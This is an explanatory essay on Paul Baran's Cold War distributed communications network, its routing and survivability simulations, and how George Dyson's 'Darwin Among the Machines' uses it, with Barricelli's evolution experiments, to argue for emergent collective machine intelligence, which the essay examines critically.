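# George Dyson on Paul Baran's Distributed Networks and the Emergence of Machine Intelligence

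## Who was Paul Baran, and why does he appear in George Dyson's book?

Paul Baran (1926–2011) was an electrical engineer at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that at the time worked almost entirely for the US Air Force. In the early 1960s he designed a communications network that could keep working after a nuclear attack. It had no central exchange. Each station passed messages to its neighbours in small addressed blocks, by whatever route was still open, a technique that engineers now call packet switching. Nobody built Baran's network, but the Internet works on the same principle. The historian of technology George Dyson includes Baran in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), a history of computing and of ideas about thinking machines. Dyson's story begins in the seventeenth century and leads towards a mind spread across the world's machines.

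### Dyson's book and its method

"All intelligence is collective," Dyson writes in a passage that Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* (1997) quoted. He argues that it arises from accumulated small mistakes, without a master plan, whether in a billion neurons or a billion microprocessors. In his account, people and computers joined by networks are now forming a larger organism of the same kind. He took his book's title from an 1863 essay in which the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, applied Darwin's new theory to machinery.

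The book spends surprisingly little time on the future, given its thesis. "I'm not a futurist; I'm a historian," Dyson (2000) said in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, a lecture at Wake Forest University. His publishers had wanted the word "future" in the subtitle, and he refused. He looks for people who "predicted the present", often ones their contemporaries ignored, reasoning that anyone who saw this far ahead may have seen a little further. He called the people in the book "a collection of heretics". The method is biased, since a historian who knows how things turned out will tend to pick the forecasters who were right and pass over equally bold ones who were wrong. It can show that an idea is old and that serious people held it, but not that the idea is true, and reviewers had doubts on that point. The philosopher Peter Suber, in his *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*,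 called the book "an argument disguised as an intellectual history" and found the history detailed but the argument only suggestive. Richard Mateosian (1997), reviewing *Darwin among the Machines* for the engineering magazine *IEEE Micro*, was not sure that it had an identifiable thesis.

Dyson discusses Baran in chapter 8, "On Distributed Communications", which is named after the series of reports in which Baran set out his network. Dyson takes other chapter titles from earlier works too, including Thomas Hobbes's "Leviathan" and Alan Turing's "On Computable Numbers". The chapter before Baran's, "Symbiogenesis", is named after the theory that complex organisms arise when simpler ones join together.

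According to Mateosian's summary, Dyson traces distributed communications from Robert Hooke to Baran. Hooke, a seventeenth-century English experimenter, devised a way to signal over long distances with an array of lanterns. His design had a five-bit character code, separate control codes and a form of encryption, which are most of the elements of a modern data link, some three centuries early. The telegraph added store-and-forward working, in which a station holds a message until the next line is free. Baran acknowledged this precedent in a passage reproduced in History of Computer Communications' *Paul Baran*. He named telegraph repeater stations and the postal system as the conventional examples of store-and-forward, and explained that his own stations would do the same thing with very little storage. Hooke's system seems to resemble Baran's without having influenced it.

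Extracts that Dyson published on the website Edge make it easier to see why he needs this line. There, Dyson (1997), in *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life* calls packet-switching protocols "a particularly virulent strain of symbiotic code". Programs that had once travelled on floppy disks could now spread from machine to machine at the speed of light. In Dyson's story, Baran's design gives computers a medium in which something collective might grow.

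### The problem of the second strike

Baran's family left Grodno, then in Poland, for the United States in 1928, and his father later opened a grocery in Philadelphia, Vinton Cerf (2012) writes in his memorial tribute *Paul Baran*. After graduating from the Drexel Institute of Technology in 1949, Baran tested components at the Eckert-Mauchly Computer Company, which was building the Univac, the first commercial computer. The parts failed so often that he decided computers had no future and left. In *An Interview with Paul Baran*, he told the historian Judy O'Neill (1990) that this misjudgment taught him never again to underestimate what technology could do with enough work. After leaving Eckert-Mauchly, he worked on radio telemetry for missile tests, then moved to Hughes Aircraft in 1955 and took evening classes in computing at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

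Hughes was bidding to design the control system for the Minuteman, an intercontinental missile that could be launched at short notice, and the work frightened Baran. "You had all these missiles that could go off by anyone's stupidity," he told Wired in 2001. He joined RAND in 1959, partly because it would leave him free to work on the problem.

Baran told O'Neill that both superpowers' missiles, and the links that controlled them, were so fragile that a surprise attack might leave the victim unable to retaliate. A government that believed an attack was coming therefore had a reason to fire at once, based on radar signals it might have misread. If enough of its forces could survive a first strike and still receive orders, it could wait. Strategists call this ability to retaliate a second-strike capability, and it deters an attack only if the other side believes it exists. The Air Force could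 harden its missile sites and scatter its aircraft, but nobody knew how to give communications comparable protection. Baran also wanted a network that could carry an order to stop, since a war can only end if the two sides can still offer and accept a surrender. Congress had forbidden RAND to study surrender, so this motive mostly went unspoken.

The military's long-distance calls went over the lines of AT&T, which held a monopoly. AT&T's switching centres formed a hierarchy of five levels. Because an analog signal picks up noise at every link, a call became hard to hear after about five links. RAND's analysts found that an attack aimed only at American strategic forces would also destroy the telephone system. AT&T would not supply maps of its network for such studies, so RAND got them "through the back door", Baran told Wired.

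Short-wave radio, the obvious alternative, was no better, because it reaches long distances by bouncing off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere that a high-altitude nuclear explosion would disrupt for hours. Frank Collbohm, RAND's president, had earlier suggested using ordinary AM broadcasting stations, whose daytime signals travel along the ground. Each station could relay a message to the next. Baran plotted the country's AM stations on RAND's Johniac computer and found plenty of paths between them. To automate the relay, he proposed adding a little digital logic at each station that would flood the network with one short message, in effect "fire" or "hold your fire". An Air Force laboratory at Rome, New York, built a version, tested it with a dozen stations and found that it worked.

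When Baran presented the scheme to the military commands in 1960, the generals agreed that it would meet the President's needs but said that they themselves needed to send much more. He returned to the design, resolved to offer them more capacity than they could use.

The larger design drew partly on the study of the brain. Baran knew the work of Warren McCulloch, a founder of neural-network theory, who described how another part of a brain could take over the function of a part that a surgeon had removed. This link is suggestive for Dyson, who is writing about machine intelligence, but Baran was interested in how the brain tolerates damage, not in how it thinks. He wanted to build a reliable system out of unreliable parts.

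### Eleven volumes and a refusal

By 1961 Baran was hard at work on the new, fully digital design and was presenting it with charts to anyone in government, industry or the universities who would listen. He later estimated that he gave at least 40 of these briefings. In September 1962 RAND issued a summary paper, *On Distributed Communications Networks*, which he presented that November at a congress sponsored by MITRE, a non-profit research corporation. An engineering journal printed the paper in March 1964, and the full series, *On Distributed Communications*, followed in eleven volumes that August.

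Baran did not want to write so much. He told O'Neill that the usual response was "It ain't gonna work," and he wrote another report to answer each objection. Engineers doubted that blocks of data could find their own way, so he and his colleague Sharla Boehm simulated the routing on a computer. Others said that every station would need a huge machine, so he drew up the hardware for a station that did not. When someone asked how thousands of users would connect, he wrote a volume on that too. None of the eleven reports was secret, and only two later ones, on weak spots and on cryptography, were classified. RAND chose neither to classify the design nor to patent it because, in Baran's view, the United States would be safer if the Soviet Union also had a survivable network.

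AT&T opposed Baran's proposal to the end, partly because its telephone engineers had been trained differently. They believed a conversation needed an unbroken circuit from end to end, so when Baran proposed opening the switch in mid-sentence, he seemed to them not to know how a telephone worked. The digital specialists at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, had no difficulty with the idea, but headquarters thought them impractical. AT&T also wanted to protect its monopoly. Baran remembered Jack Osterman of AT&T telling him that the scheme could not possibly work, and that even if it did, AT&T would not allow the "creation of a competitor to ourselves". This is Baran's account, given decades later, but the technical objection at least makes sense in a company where every new part had to work with all the old ones.

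RAND went ahead without the telephone company. In its *Recommendation to the Air Staff Development of the Distributed Adaptive Message-Block Network* (1965), a letter Collbohm signed on 30 August 1965, RAND asked the Air Force to fund only research and development, although Baran spoke in later interviews of a formal recommendation to build the network. RAND suggested starting with about five million dollars and conceded that there could be "no certainty of success". It also preferred contractors from the computer field to firms that knew only analog equipment. Baran estimated that the whole system, with 400 switching stations and 100,000 simultaneous users, would cost between 60 and 100 million dollars a year. RAND put existing military spending on communications at between half a billion and three billion dollars.

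A review committee under MITRE reported in favour of the network. Then the Department of Defense ruled that a long-distance network serving more than one service belonged to the Defense Communications Agency, a new body with almost no digital expertise. Baran talked it over with Frank Eldridge, a former RAND colleague who now had a say in the department's communications budget. Both expected the agency to fail, and sceptics would then cite the failure as proof for years to come. Baran told Wired that he "pulled the plug on the whole baby" in 1966, when the funding was stopped at his urging before work began.

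### Baran, Davies and the ARPANET

Popular histories often trace the Internet directly to this plan. *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors, Hackers*, an essay on how people have written the Internet's history, cites the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling, whose widely circulated account opens with RAND wondering how the authorities would communicate after a nuclear war. EBSCO's reference article *Paul Baran* goes further and says the ARPANET, the Internet's direct ancestor, was created for that purpose. When Wired suggested to Baran that this was a myth, he agreed.

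The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) built the ARPANET so that researchers could share computers. ARPA official Robert Taylor had terminals that each connected to a different computer, and in 1966 he proposed a network that would let any terminal reach any of them. At first, ARPA had not decided how to connect the computers.

In 1965 Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, arrived at much the same method as Baran. Davies named it packet switching; Baran had called his version "distributed adaptive message block switching". Davies had visited RAND while Baran worked there, but Baran thought he himself had probably been out of town, and he never doubted that Davies had worked independently. When the two met years later, Davies said that Baran might have got there first, "but I got the name first". In 1967 Davies presented his ideas to American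 researchers, who used them in planning the ARPANET.

The evidence on how much Baran influenced the ARPANET is mixed. His 1967 pocket calendar, which he checked for O'Neill, lists Lawrence Roberts, who led the project, on 28 February and 13 November. It also lists a meeting on the "ARPA Network" on 31 October, with Leonard Kleinrock of UCLA among those present. So the planners knew Baran and talked with him. Baran also recalled Roberts saying that others had wanted to put all the shared resources on one central computer, and that the RAND reports had either caused or contributed to Roberts's choice of a distributed network. But Robert Kahn, who worked for the contractor that built the system, told Baran that he had known nothing of the reports, and Baran believed him.

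The calendar is good evidence of contact but not of what anyone said, and the remark by Roberts comes to us through Baran. Together they support the modest claim that Baran's work probably helped settle the design of the ARPANET but had no part in its purpose. Baran claimed no more than that, and told a reunion of the network's builders, "Hey fellas, I didn't do the ARPANET." He thought inventions grow like cathedrals, with each newcomer laying a block on the old foundations and then claiming to have built the whole cathedral.

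### Baran's verdict on the book

Suber lists Baran among the "nearly forgotten figures" whom Dyson brought back. That was true among the general public but less so among engineers, since the National Academy of Engineering had elected him in 1996, the year before the book came out, for the concept of packet switching. Baran was still alive when the book was published, and he wrote to Dyson's publisher. His old RAND colleague Willis Ware (1997) passed on part of the letter in a message headed *Darwin Among the Machines*.

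Baran was delighted with Dyson's book. He complained that too many writers bend the facts to fit a story they have already decided on, or cite works they have not read carefully. Dyson had read his references and had got things "exactly right, certainly for all the matters that I know about first hand". Baran may have enjoyed appearing in a good book, but his praise carries weight because he was strict about evidence. He told Wired that he believed nothing about the period unless he could find it in documents of the time. In *Perfection in grenade throwing* (Times Higher Education, 1998), the biologist Lynn Margulis praised Dyson for making no attempt to "separate the fables from the facts". Her comment might have raised a worry about the book's accuracy, which Baran's praise answers.

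Baran knew RAND, AT&T and the design of a network at first hand, so he is a reliable source for the history in chapter 8. In the passages that Ware circulated, he mentions stopping to think about "the implications raised" but doesn't say whether he accepted them. He offered no opinion on whether such a network could ever become intelligent.

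## How does Baran's network work without a central controller?

Each station in Baran's network follows the same short rule for passing messages on, using only what it can measure on its own links. No station directs the others or holds a map of the whole network. For this to work after an attack, enough of the network has to stay connected, which is the problem Baran studied first, and the stations have to route messages through whatever is left.

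### Three kinds of network

In a centralized network, every station has a single link to one switching centre, forming a star. The equipment is simple, but one hit on the centre cuts off every station. A decentralized network, such as AT&T's, joins several stars through their hubs, and destroying a few hubs still breaks communication. In a distributed network, as Baran (1965) defined it in *A Briefing on the Distributed Adaptive Message-Block Network*, each station connects only to its nearest neighbours, like the knots in a fishnet, so there are no hubs.

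Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, compared such networks by their survivability, the percentage of stations that survive an attack and can still reach the largest group of survivors. Suppose an attack on 324 stations leaves 200 surviving, of which 170 can all reach one another and 30 are in small isolated groups. Survivability is then 170 out of 324, or about 52 percent. The other 30 are excluded because Baran wanted to know how much of the network could still act together.

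He also needed a measure of how many links a network had. A network that connects all its stations with the fewest possible links has a redundancy level of one. A network with twice as many links has a level of two, and so on. In a large grid, each station away from the edge has twice as many links as the redundancy level, so it has four at level two, six at level three and eight at level four.

### Simulated attacks

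Baran modeled the network as a square grid of 18 by 18 stations, 324 in all. He used a computer to simulate destroying stations at random, each with the same probability, and measured the largest group of survivors that could still communicate. He varied the probability from zero to one and repeated the simulation at several redundancy levels.

If an attack destroys half the stations, survivability cannot exceed about 50 percent, however good the communications are. Baran was interested in the additional loss, the stations that were intact but cut off. Networks with few links broke into disconnected groups under light attack. At a redundancy level of about three, the additional loss was negligible even under very heavy attack, and raising the level beyond four gained little.

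A few extra links are enough partly because they make a station much less likely to lose all its neighbours. At level three, a station has six neighbours. If an attack destroys half of all stations at random, a surviving station has a 0.5<sup>6</sup> chance, or less than 2 percent, of losing all six. At level one, with two neighbours, the chance is 25 percent. An attack can also cut off whole groups of stations, so these figures cover only part of the loss.

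Those larger groups explain the other main result. Each network held up well as the damage increased up to a point, then deteriorated rapidly. By then, the gaps between surviving stations had begun to join up, and the one large group was breaking into separate groups. Mathematicians call this point a percolation threshold. On an infinite grid with six links per station, it comes when exactly half the stations are gone, although on a grid of 324 the change is more gradual. In 1965 Baran said that such networks could keep good communications with "perhaps half" of their stations destroyed. That figure is safer than the one he gave Wired in 2001, when he said the enemy could destroy "50, 60, 70 percent of the targets or more".

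A real enemy would not fire at random, so Baran also considered an attack meant to cut the network in two. If the cut had to cross 32 links and each weapon had an even chance of destroying its target, the enemy would need 288 weapons, nine per link, for a better than 90 percent chance of success. Even then, almost half the stations would remain in one connected group. Baran concluded that an attack spread evenly over all the stations was the worst case he knew of. His conclusion is reasonable for a regular grid, but a network with two halves joined by only a few links would be much easier to cut.

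Broken links did less harm than lost stations. With every station intact, links could be out of order about half the time with little effect on the network. Baran could therefore plan on cheap links, including low-altitude satellites, which repeatedly drop below the horizon.

### Fixed paths and free choice

For these results, Baran assumed that the network could find any surviving route, an ability he called perfect switching. The more common practice was to choose a few separate paths between each pair of stations in advance. Baran simulated this method too, with three paths for each pair, and found that it lost a lot of communication even when stations and links were only slightly unreliable.

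For example, suppose three fixed, separate paths connect two surviving stations. Each path has five relay stations, and each relay survives with probability 0.5. A path works only if all five relays survive, which has a probability of 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3 percent. The probability that at least one path works is 1 − (1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>)<sup>3</sup>, or about 9 percent.

The same fifteen relays can be arranged in five columns of three, with every relay linked to all three in the next column. If messages can take any surviving route, they get through as long as each column has at least one survivor. The probability of that is (1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>)<sup>5</sup>, or about 51 percent. The extra links help only if stations can choose among them after the damage is done, because stations that must keep to three fixed paths never use them.

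*On Distributed Communications V* (Baran, 1964), a history of earlier designs, describes one of the methods between these extremes, which Todd Williams of the Rome Air Development Center proposed in 1959. A call to a station in the north-east could move only north or east. This kept calls from going round in circles but ruled out detours to the south or west. When Sharla Boehm simulated the method on the 324-station grid, some stations in the largest surviving group could not reach others in the same group, although a route existed.

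A map of links can therefore be misleading. Baran mentioned a large network of the time that looked like a spider's web on paper, but its switches barely connected the links running in one direction with those running in the other. In practice, it was closer to two separate networks lying on top of each other.

Baran ruled out having a central computer keep track of every link and work out every route. That would allow perfect switching, but the computer would be a very attractive target. The stations would also have to report to it which links were still working, and an enemy might be listening.

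### Hot-potato routing on a small grid

Baran's alternative was hot-potato routing, in which each station passes each message on as fast as it can. The network first cuts all traffic into message blocks of 1,024 bits. In the 1965 version, 866 of those bits are data. The rest include the addresses of the destination and the sender, a code for detecting errors, and a handover number, which starts at zero and goes up by one every time a station passes the block on.

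Consider a grid of nine stations:

```
A — B — C
|   |   |
D — E — F
|   |   |
G — H — I
```

Station E keeps a table with a row for every other station and a column for each of its own four links. It starts with no information, so it sets every entry to a high number. Then a block that began at A arrives over the link from B. Its handover number is 2, because it has gone from A to B and from B to E, so E enters a 2 in the row for A, under the link to B. Another block from A arrives through D, also with a 2. A third, which has travelled through B, C and F, arrives with a 4.

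E can now send blocks to A, although nobody has given it A's location. The method assumes that links work equally well in both directions, so the shortest way from A is also the shortest way back. When E has a block for A, B and D are equally good routes, so it picks one at random. If that link is busy or dead, E uses the other without waiting. If neither is free, it tries a longer way, such as through F, and sometimes it has to send the block back over the link it arrived on.

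E also keeps a copy of the block until the next station confirms that it arrived intact. If no confirmation comes, E sends the copy in another direction. Blocks from the same message may travel by different routes and arrive out of order, so the receiving end sorts them.

Baran liked to explain this by describing a postman who looks at the return address and postmark on every letter that reaches his office. Letters from San Francisco that arrive from the west have more recent postmarks than those that arrive from the east, so the postman concludes that he should send letters for San Francisco west.

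Now suppose an attack destroys B. E finds that its link to B is dead and uses D instead. Before the attack, blocks from A reached F with a handover number of 3 whether they came through E or C, so F's table treats the two routes as equal. But C's only other neighbour was B, so C can no longer reach A. F's link to C still works, and its table still lists 3 for that route. If F sends a block for A through C, the block will come straight back.

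This is why stations also have to forget. In the simplest version of the rule, a station recorded the lowest handover number it had ever seen on each link, and F would have kept its outdated 3 for ever. Baran therefore made each station move the old entry part of the way towards each new measurement:

new entry = old entry + K × (measured number − old entry)

K is a constant between zero and one. Eventually, a block from A will reach F through D and E, go on to C because F's other links are busy, and return to F with a handover number of 5. If K is 0.6, F's entry for the link to C rises from 3 to 4.2, and a second such block raises it to about 4.7. The entry for E is still 3, so F now tries E before C.

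Each measurement moves the table entry only part of the way toward the new value, so one faulty handover number does little damage. Baran called this "sceptical learning", and he allowed K to differ depending on whether the new number was higher or lower than the old one. The same mechanism lets a user reconnect somewhere else, because the tables adjust after a few seconds of dummy traffic from the new location.

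### The simulation of 49 stations

In *On Distributed Communications II*, Boehm and Baran (1964) tested the routing rule by simulating a seven-by-seven grid of stations, each with up to eight links, on an IBM 7090 computer. The computer's memory could not hold the tables for a larger network. Simulating one second of the network's operation took about nine minutes.

At the start, the stations had no information about one another. The program sent blocks from every station to destinations chosen at random, and replaced each block that arrived with a new one. Boehm and Baran reported the results of a run with 98 blocks in the network at any time and a redundancy level of four. In the first fifteenth of a second, the network delivered 271 blocks after an average of 10.3 handovers each. After about half a second, the average had fallen to 4 and the network was delivering around 700 blocks every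 fifteenth of a second. The shortest possible routes on a grid like this average about 3.3 links, so the blocks were travelling roughly a quarter farther than necessary. Baran sometimes gave the learning time as half a second and sometimes as one second. Both figures fit this run, because nearly all the improvement came in the first half-second.

Stations learned faster when there was more traffic, since traffic was their only source of information. Those on the edge of the grid did best because they had fewer links to learn about, followed by those in the middle because they handled the most traffic. The network could carry about half of its maximum load before routes became much longer.

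The simulation also exposed faults in the rule. Under some conditions two stations kept passing a block back and forth, and Boehm and Baran had to change the rule to stop it. The program also dropped any block whose handover number exceeded a set limit. In the printed run it dropped roughly one block in a hundred, which was far too many for computers exchanging data.

Smith (1964), in the third volume of *On Distributed Communications*, simulated networks of about 100 stations. When the network was busy, stations held back new traffic from their own users and briefly delayed blocks passing through. Smith calculated that fewer than one block in 100 million would be lost. He could not observe such rare losses in a simulation, so he used a mathematical model that agreed with the simulations for more common events. Baran told O'Neill that Boehm and Smith had programmed their models independently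 so that they could compare the results.

In *The Beginnings of Packet Switching*, Baran (2002) recalled a test in which half the network was instantly destroyed and the rest was routing traffic effectively again in less than a second. All of this evidence comes from small simulated networks. In *On Distributed Communications XI*, a summary of the whole project, Baran (1964) admitted that no one had built or even fully designed all the hardware.

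### What Baran took from the study of minds

In the Wired interview, Baran illustrated McCulloch's point about damaged brains with his own ageing memory. When he could not find a word he used a synonym, but he had more trouble with proper nouns "because there's lower redundancy", meaning that there is usually only one route to a name. The comparison between brain and network has limits. In McCulloch's account, a function moves from one part of the brain to another, whereas Baran's stations all do the same job from the start, so only the traffic has to move.

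The evidence that McCulloch influenced Baran comes from what Baran said long afterwards, a kind of evidence he distrusted. He had no reason to invent this influence, but Claude Shannon's influence on him is easier to document.

The early history in Baran's fifth volume begins with a mechanical mouse that Shannon, the founder of information theory, had shown could find its way through a maze. The mouse followed a fairly simple rule that almost always led it through the whole maze, though this wasn't guaranteed. Baran called this a heuristic method, meaning one that usually finds a good answer but isn't certain to. He pointed out that the mouse was not a distributed system, since one central mechanism controlled it. His own design is like a maze with a small controller at every junction, where messages take the place of the mouse.

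A 1958 military study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had suggested another kind of mouse, which would put a chalk mark on each junction it passed. Baran saw that to do this in a communications network, either the message would have to carry a list of all the stations it had visited or the stations would have to remember a great deal of old traffic. His handover number avoids both by recording only how far a block has come, which is all a station needs to compare its links.

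In the same volume Baran listed six groups interested in distributed networks, and put "those concerned with artificial intelligence" first. People who studied communication within organisms and organizations came second, and military planners came last, although he said he was writing mainly from their point of view. The list shows that in 1964 Baran saw a connection between his work and research on machine intelligence, though he did not say that the network itself was intelligent.

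Baran and Boehm said that the network learned, by which they meant that each station used the information it had collected to choose the link on the shortest route to each destination. They measured learning across the network by adding up the entries in all the tables. A lower total meant that the network had learned better.

The stations do learn in a narrow sense, because they acquire information that nobody has given them and make better choices as a result. But the designers set the goal, and the network has no way to change it. Baran explained that the same rule would find the cheapest routes instead of the shortest if each handover added the cost of using the link instead of adding one, but the designers would have to make that change. The network also could not correct its own rule, so Boehm and Baran had to step in when blocks began to bounce.

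The network as a whole finds complete routes, which no station can do alone. Station E only ranks its four links, and the route to A comes from many stations each making this kind of choice. Baran wrote that each station sees its surroundings "through myopic eyes" and yet "the overall system adapts". He called a small distributed network "a meaningless entity" because only large ones would have the properties he wanted. In his 2002 article, he credited the simple routing rule with "remarkable intelligence", by which he meant its ability to send traffic efficiently and respond quickly to damage.

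## How does Dyson get from a communications network to a mind?

Dyson makes his argument in short reflections at the ends of his chapters rather than step by step. Suber found these intriguing but "not closely tied to evidence in the chapter". He took the idea seriously and wanted more of it, though he acknowledged that perhaps nobody could yet argue it in the detail philosophers expect. This reconstruction draws on extracts from the book, passages that reviewers quoted, and remarks Dyson made in the three years after it came out.

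1. All intelligence is collective. It belongs to a whole whose parts have little or none of it.
2. Complex structures arise when simpler ones join together.
3. A network without a centre lets code copy, combine and run on many machines at once.
4. Use and money select the code that spreads.

Therefore an intelligence can form that nobody designed and that nobody fully understands or controls.

### Intelligent wholes and unintelligent parts

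Much of Dyson's case for collective intelligence comes from Nils Barricelli, an Italian-Norwegian mathematician and virus geneticist. In 1963 Barricelli pointed out that a neuron needs no intelligence to function, yet nobody concludes that the person it belongs to is unintelligent. He thought people wrongly drew that kind of conclusion about evolution. An organism needs no intelligence to die or fail to breed, but a species can still solve problems over many generations. In the extracts he published on Edge, Dyson applies the same reasoning to computers, arguing that machines could be intelligent collectively even if no single machine acts intelligently.

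This answers a bad objection but gives no reason to believe the conclusion. Every intelligence could be collective even if most collections are not intelligent. Suber lists some of the collectives in the book that do solve problems beyond their members, including free markets and teams of human calculators. In each of these, something combines the small contributions into a solution, such as prices in a market or a plan that divides up a calculation. Dyson needs something on the network that combines contributions in this way.

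He also uses "intelligence" very broadly. "Efficient search is what intelligence is all about," he writes, and by that standard evolution is intelligent because it finds good designs among a vast number of bad ones. Hot-potato routing would also qualify, in a small way, because it finds good routes. But most people expect a mind to have beliefs and aims of its own. Showing that a network could become very good at searching would not establish that it could become a mind in this fuller sense, and Dyson tends to move from the first claim to the second without saying so.

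### Barricelli's universe of 512 numbers

The idea that complex things form by joining has a long history in biology. The Russian botanist Konstantin Merezhkovsky named it symbiogenesis in 1909. Lichens, which are partnerships between algae and fungi, were the familiar example, but a leading American cell biologist dismissed the larger theory as "an entertaining fantasy". Margulis, the biologist who reviewed Dyson's book warmly, did the most to revive it. She argued, and biologists now accept, that mitochondria, which release energy from food in cells, and chloroplasts, which capture energy from sunlight, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own.

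Barricelli went further and proposed that genes themselves had started out as independent, virus-like organisms. In his first report, published in Italian in 1954 and now available in English as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (Barricelli, 2026), he argued that mutation and selection alone could not have started evolution. His reason was partly arithmetical. A gene with only two forms can evolve only from one to the other. If *n* such genes join, the result has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible varieties, which is 1,024 for ten genes and more than a million for twenty, so selection has many more varieties to act on.

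He tested the theory in the spring of 1953 on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which had about five kilobytes of memory. His "universe" was a ring of 512 cells, each either empty or containing a number. He filled it with random numbers by drawing playing cards from a shuffled pack.

Barricelli (1962) explains the rules in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories*. In each generation, a number moves by its own value, so a 4 moves four cells to the right and a −3 moves three to the left. If the cell where it lands held a different number, a second copy also appears, shifted from the starting cell by that other number's value. Suppose cell 10 contains a 4 and cell 14 a −3. The 4 moves to cell 14, and because a −3 was there, another 4 appears three cells to the left of the starting point, in cell 7. Alone, the 4 would have moved without multiplying, so a number can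 reproduce only when different numbers are present. When two different numbers arrive in the same cell, a further rule either leaves it empty or puts a new number there, which counts as a mutation.

In one small example, the numbers 5, 1 and −3 settled within a few generations into a repeating pattern of eight cells: 5, −3, 1, −3, empty, −3, 1, empty. The pattern then reproduced as a unit. Barricelli called such patterns symbioorganisms. Some exchanged parts, much as organisms do in sexual reproduction. Others were parasites that could copy themselves only beside a host. When he deleted numbers at random from a group of neighbouring patterns, together they often restored the original.

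In the full-sized universe, however, evolution soon stopped. Within a few hundred generations, a single simple variety had filled all 512 cells. Mutations came only from collisions between different numbers, and these collisions no longer occurred. When Barricelli changed the mutation rule, either a different variety took over or the universe stayed disordered.

Barricelli eventually restarted evolution by adding variety. He used different mutation rules in different stretches of the ring and ran several universes in parallel, with slightly different reproduction rules. Every 200 or 500 generations, he swapped a run of 50 to 100 numbers between two of them. Change then continued for thousands of generations. Most of the new varieties that spread came from crossing, although mutations were far more common. When he put a pattern from generation 5,000 into the same universe as a related one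 from generation 1,800, the later pattern wiped out the earlier one in fewer than 30 generations.

Dyson calls this "really the significance of the Internet". In his Wake Forest lecture, he said that the memory of one computer is a small, flat world, and that a network gives code many more directions to move in. Barricelli's experiments support the claim that joining can produce new self-copying wholes. They are weaker evidence that connecting separate worlds keeps evolution going, because Barricelli varied the rules and exchanged numbers in the same runs. He admitted that he didn't fully understand why the method had worked, and when he later tried it with other rules, it usually failed.

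The end of the long experiment is also awkward for Dyson. After generation 4,000, one family of patterns took over all three connected universes and wiped out a more cooperative rival, which had arisen when two species merged. The exchanges that had restarted evolution also let the winner spread. Dyson saw a similar danger in software. In *CODE*, a discussion by Brockman, Dyson and colleagues (1998), he estimated that Microsoft's Windows ran on 80 to 90 percent of chips and worried that operating systems were losing their diversity.

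Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*, rebuilt Barricelli's system on modern machines and extended it to two dimensions. Sparse random numbers again organised themselves into repeating patterns that spread. They noted that Barricelli had lacked the resources to test his claims about lifelike behaviour rigorously, and they left most of that testing for later. Barricelli asked readers not to treat his numbers as alive.

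### Packet switching as symbiotic code

Dyson reads the history of software as the same process on a larger scale. Single machine instructions combined into subroutines, short sequences that many programs could share. Subroutines combined into programming languages and operating systems, and each successful system attracted more programs that depended on it. The web browser began as a separate program that worked alongside the operating system. In 1998, when Microsoft was merging the two, Dyson compared this to the way early cells absorbed free-living partners. The comparison is loose, as he half admitted, because Microsoft had imitated the leading browser, Netscape, without absorbing it.

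Dyson calls packet-switching protocols a "virulent strain of symbiotic code", by which he seems to mean that they spread very fast and do so by helping their hosts. A protocol is a set of rules that every machine on the network has to follow. A computer that runs it can reach all the others, so its owner has a good reason to install it, and each new machine makes the protocol more useful to the next owner. The protocol also carries other programs from host to host. A program that once ran on one computer at a time can now run on millions, as the same genes operate in every cell of a body.

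But the protocol only moves the code. Baran's stations treat a block the same way whether it contains part of a program or part of a weather report. Code combines at the ends of the network, where programmers and computers use it. Andrew Leonard, who reviewed the book for Salon, wrote that Dyson never makes it clear how routers, fast cables and floods of data would amount to an intelligent species. This is a real gap in the argument, because Dyson explains how code travels but says much less about how moving code becomes thought.

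Readers have disagreed about how much Dyson claims for the network. Tal Cohen (1998), reviewing the book on his website, took him to mean that a conscious mind will inevitably evolve from present technology. But a sentence Cohen quotes begins "What mind, if any", which leaves open whether there will be one. Mateosian wrote more cautiously that Baran's scheme provides the distributed control and room for growth "to support global intelligence".

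Dyson's examples suggest that he treats the network as a favourable condition. It can't be necessary for intelligence in general, since he counts brains and evolution as intelligent and neither needed packet switching. People were also sharing and recombining software on floppy disks before most computers had a network connection. The network can't be sufficient either, because his argument also depends on code worth spreading and something to select it. The network adds speed and a vast number of hosts.

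The need for a network without a centre is less obvious. Code can travel through a central exchange, as it did when people connected computers by telephone. But a centre gives somebody a place to inspect the traffic or shut it off. Baran's design therefore matters more to Dyson's claim that nobody would control the new intelligence than to his claim that it would arise.

### Design, money and selection

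Dyson argued that programs on real computers survive by being useful and making money, whereas the numbers in Barricelli's universe survived according to its rules. VisiCalc, the program that made spreadsheets popular after 1979, spread because people wanted what it did. A program that sells attracts investment, which pays for more copies and further development, while a company drops one that nobody buys. Dyson compared this to scattering grass seed in a park and watching where the paths form. He thought even very clever programmers could rarely predict what would succeed.

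When Dyson presented this view at Microsoft, some programmers took it as a criticism of their work. In *CODE II*, a debate between Simonyi and Farmer (1998), the physicist J. Doyne Farmer made their objection precise. He accepted much of the comparison between cells and operating systems but said that new versions come from random variation in nature and from conscious design in software.

Dyson had raised a version of this objection in the book, asking how software can resemble a living thing when people design and reproduce it. He replied that software should be compared to DNA, which doesn't reproduce by itself either but depends on the machinery of a cell to copy it. On this view, a program's dependence on computers and people makes it more like the genetic material of living things.

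That answers half of the objection well, by showing that software can evolve even if it needs help to copy itself. It doesn't answer Farmer's half, because mutations in DNA happen regardless of whether they would be useful, whereas a programmer changes code to achieve something.

Dyson has a better reply in *CODE*, where he says that nobody could engineer a system as complicated as Windows 95 from scratch. Its makers had to build it out of parts that already worked. People can design every part of a system without anyone designing the whole, as happens with cities. This makes it easier to defend the claim that an intelligence might form without a designer. But the people who design the parts can look ahead, notice what is happening and change course, which natural selection cannot do. Dyson himself called the biological analogy "highly tenuous".

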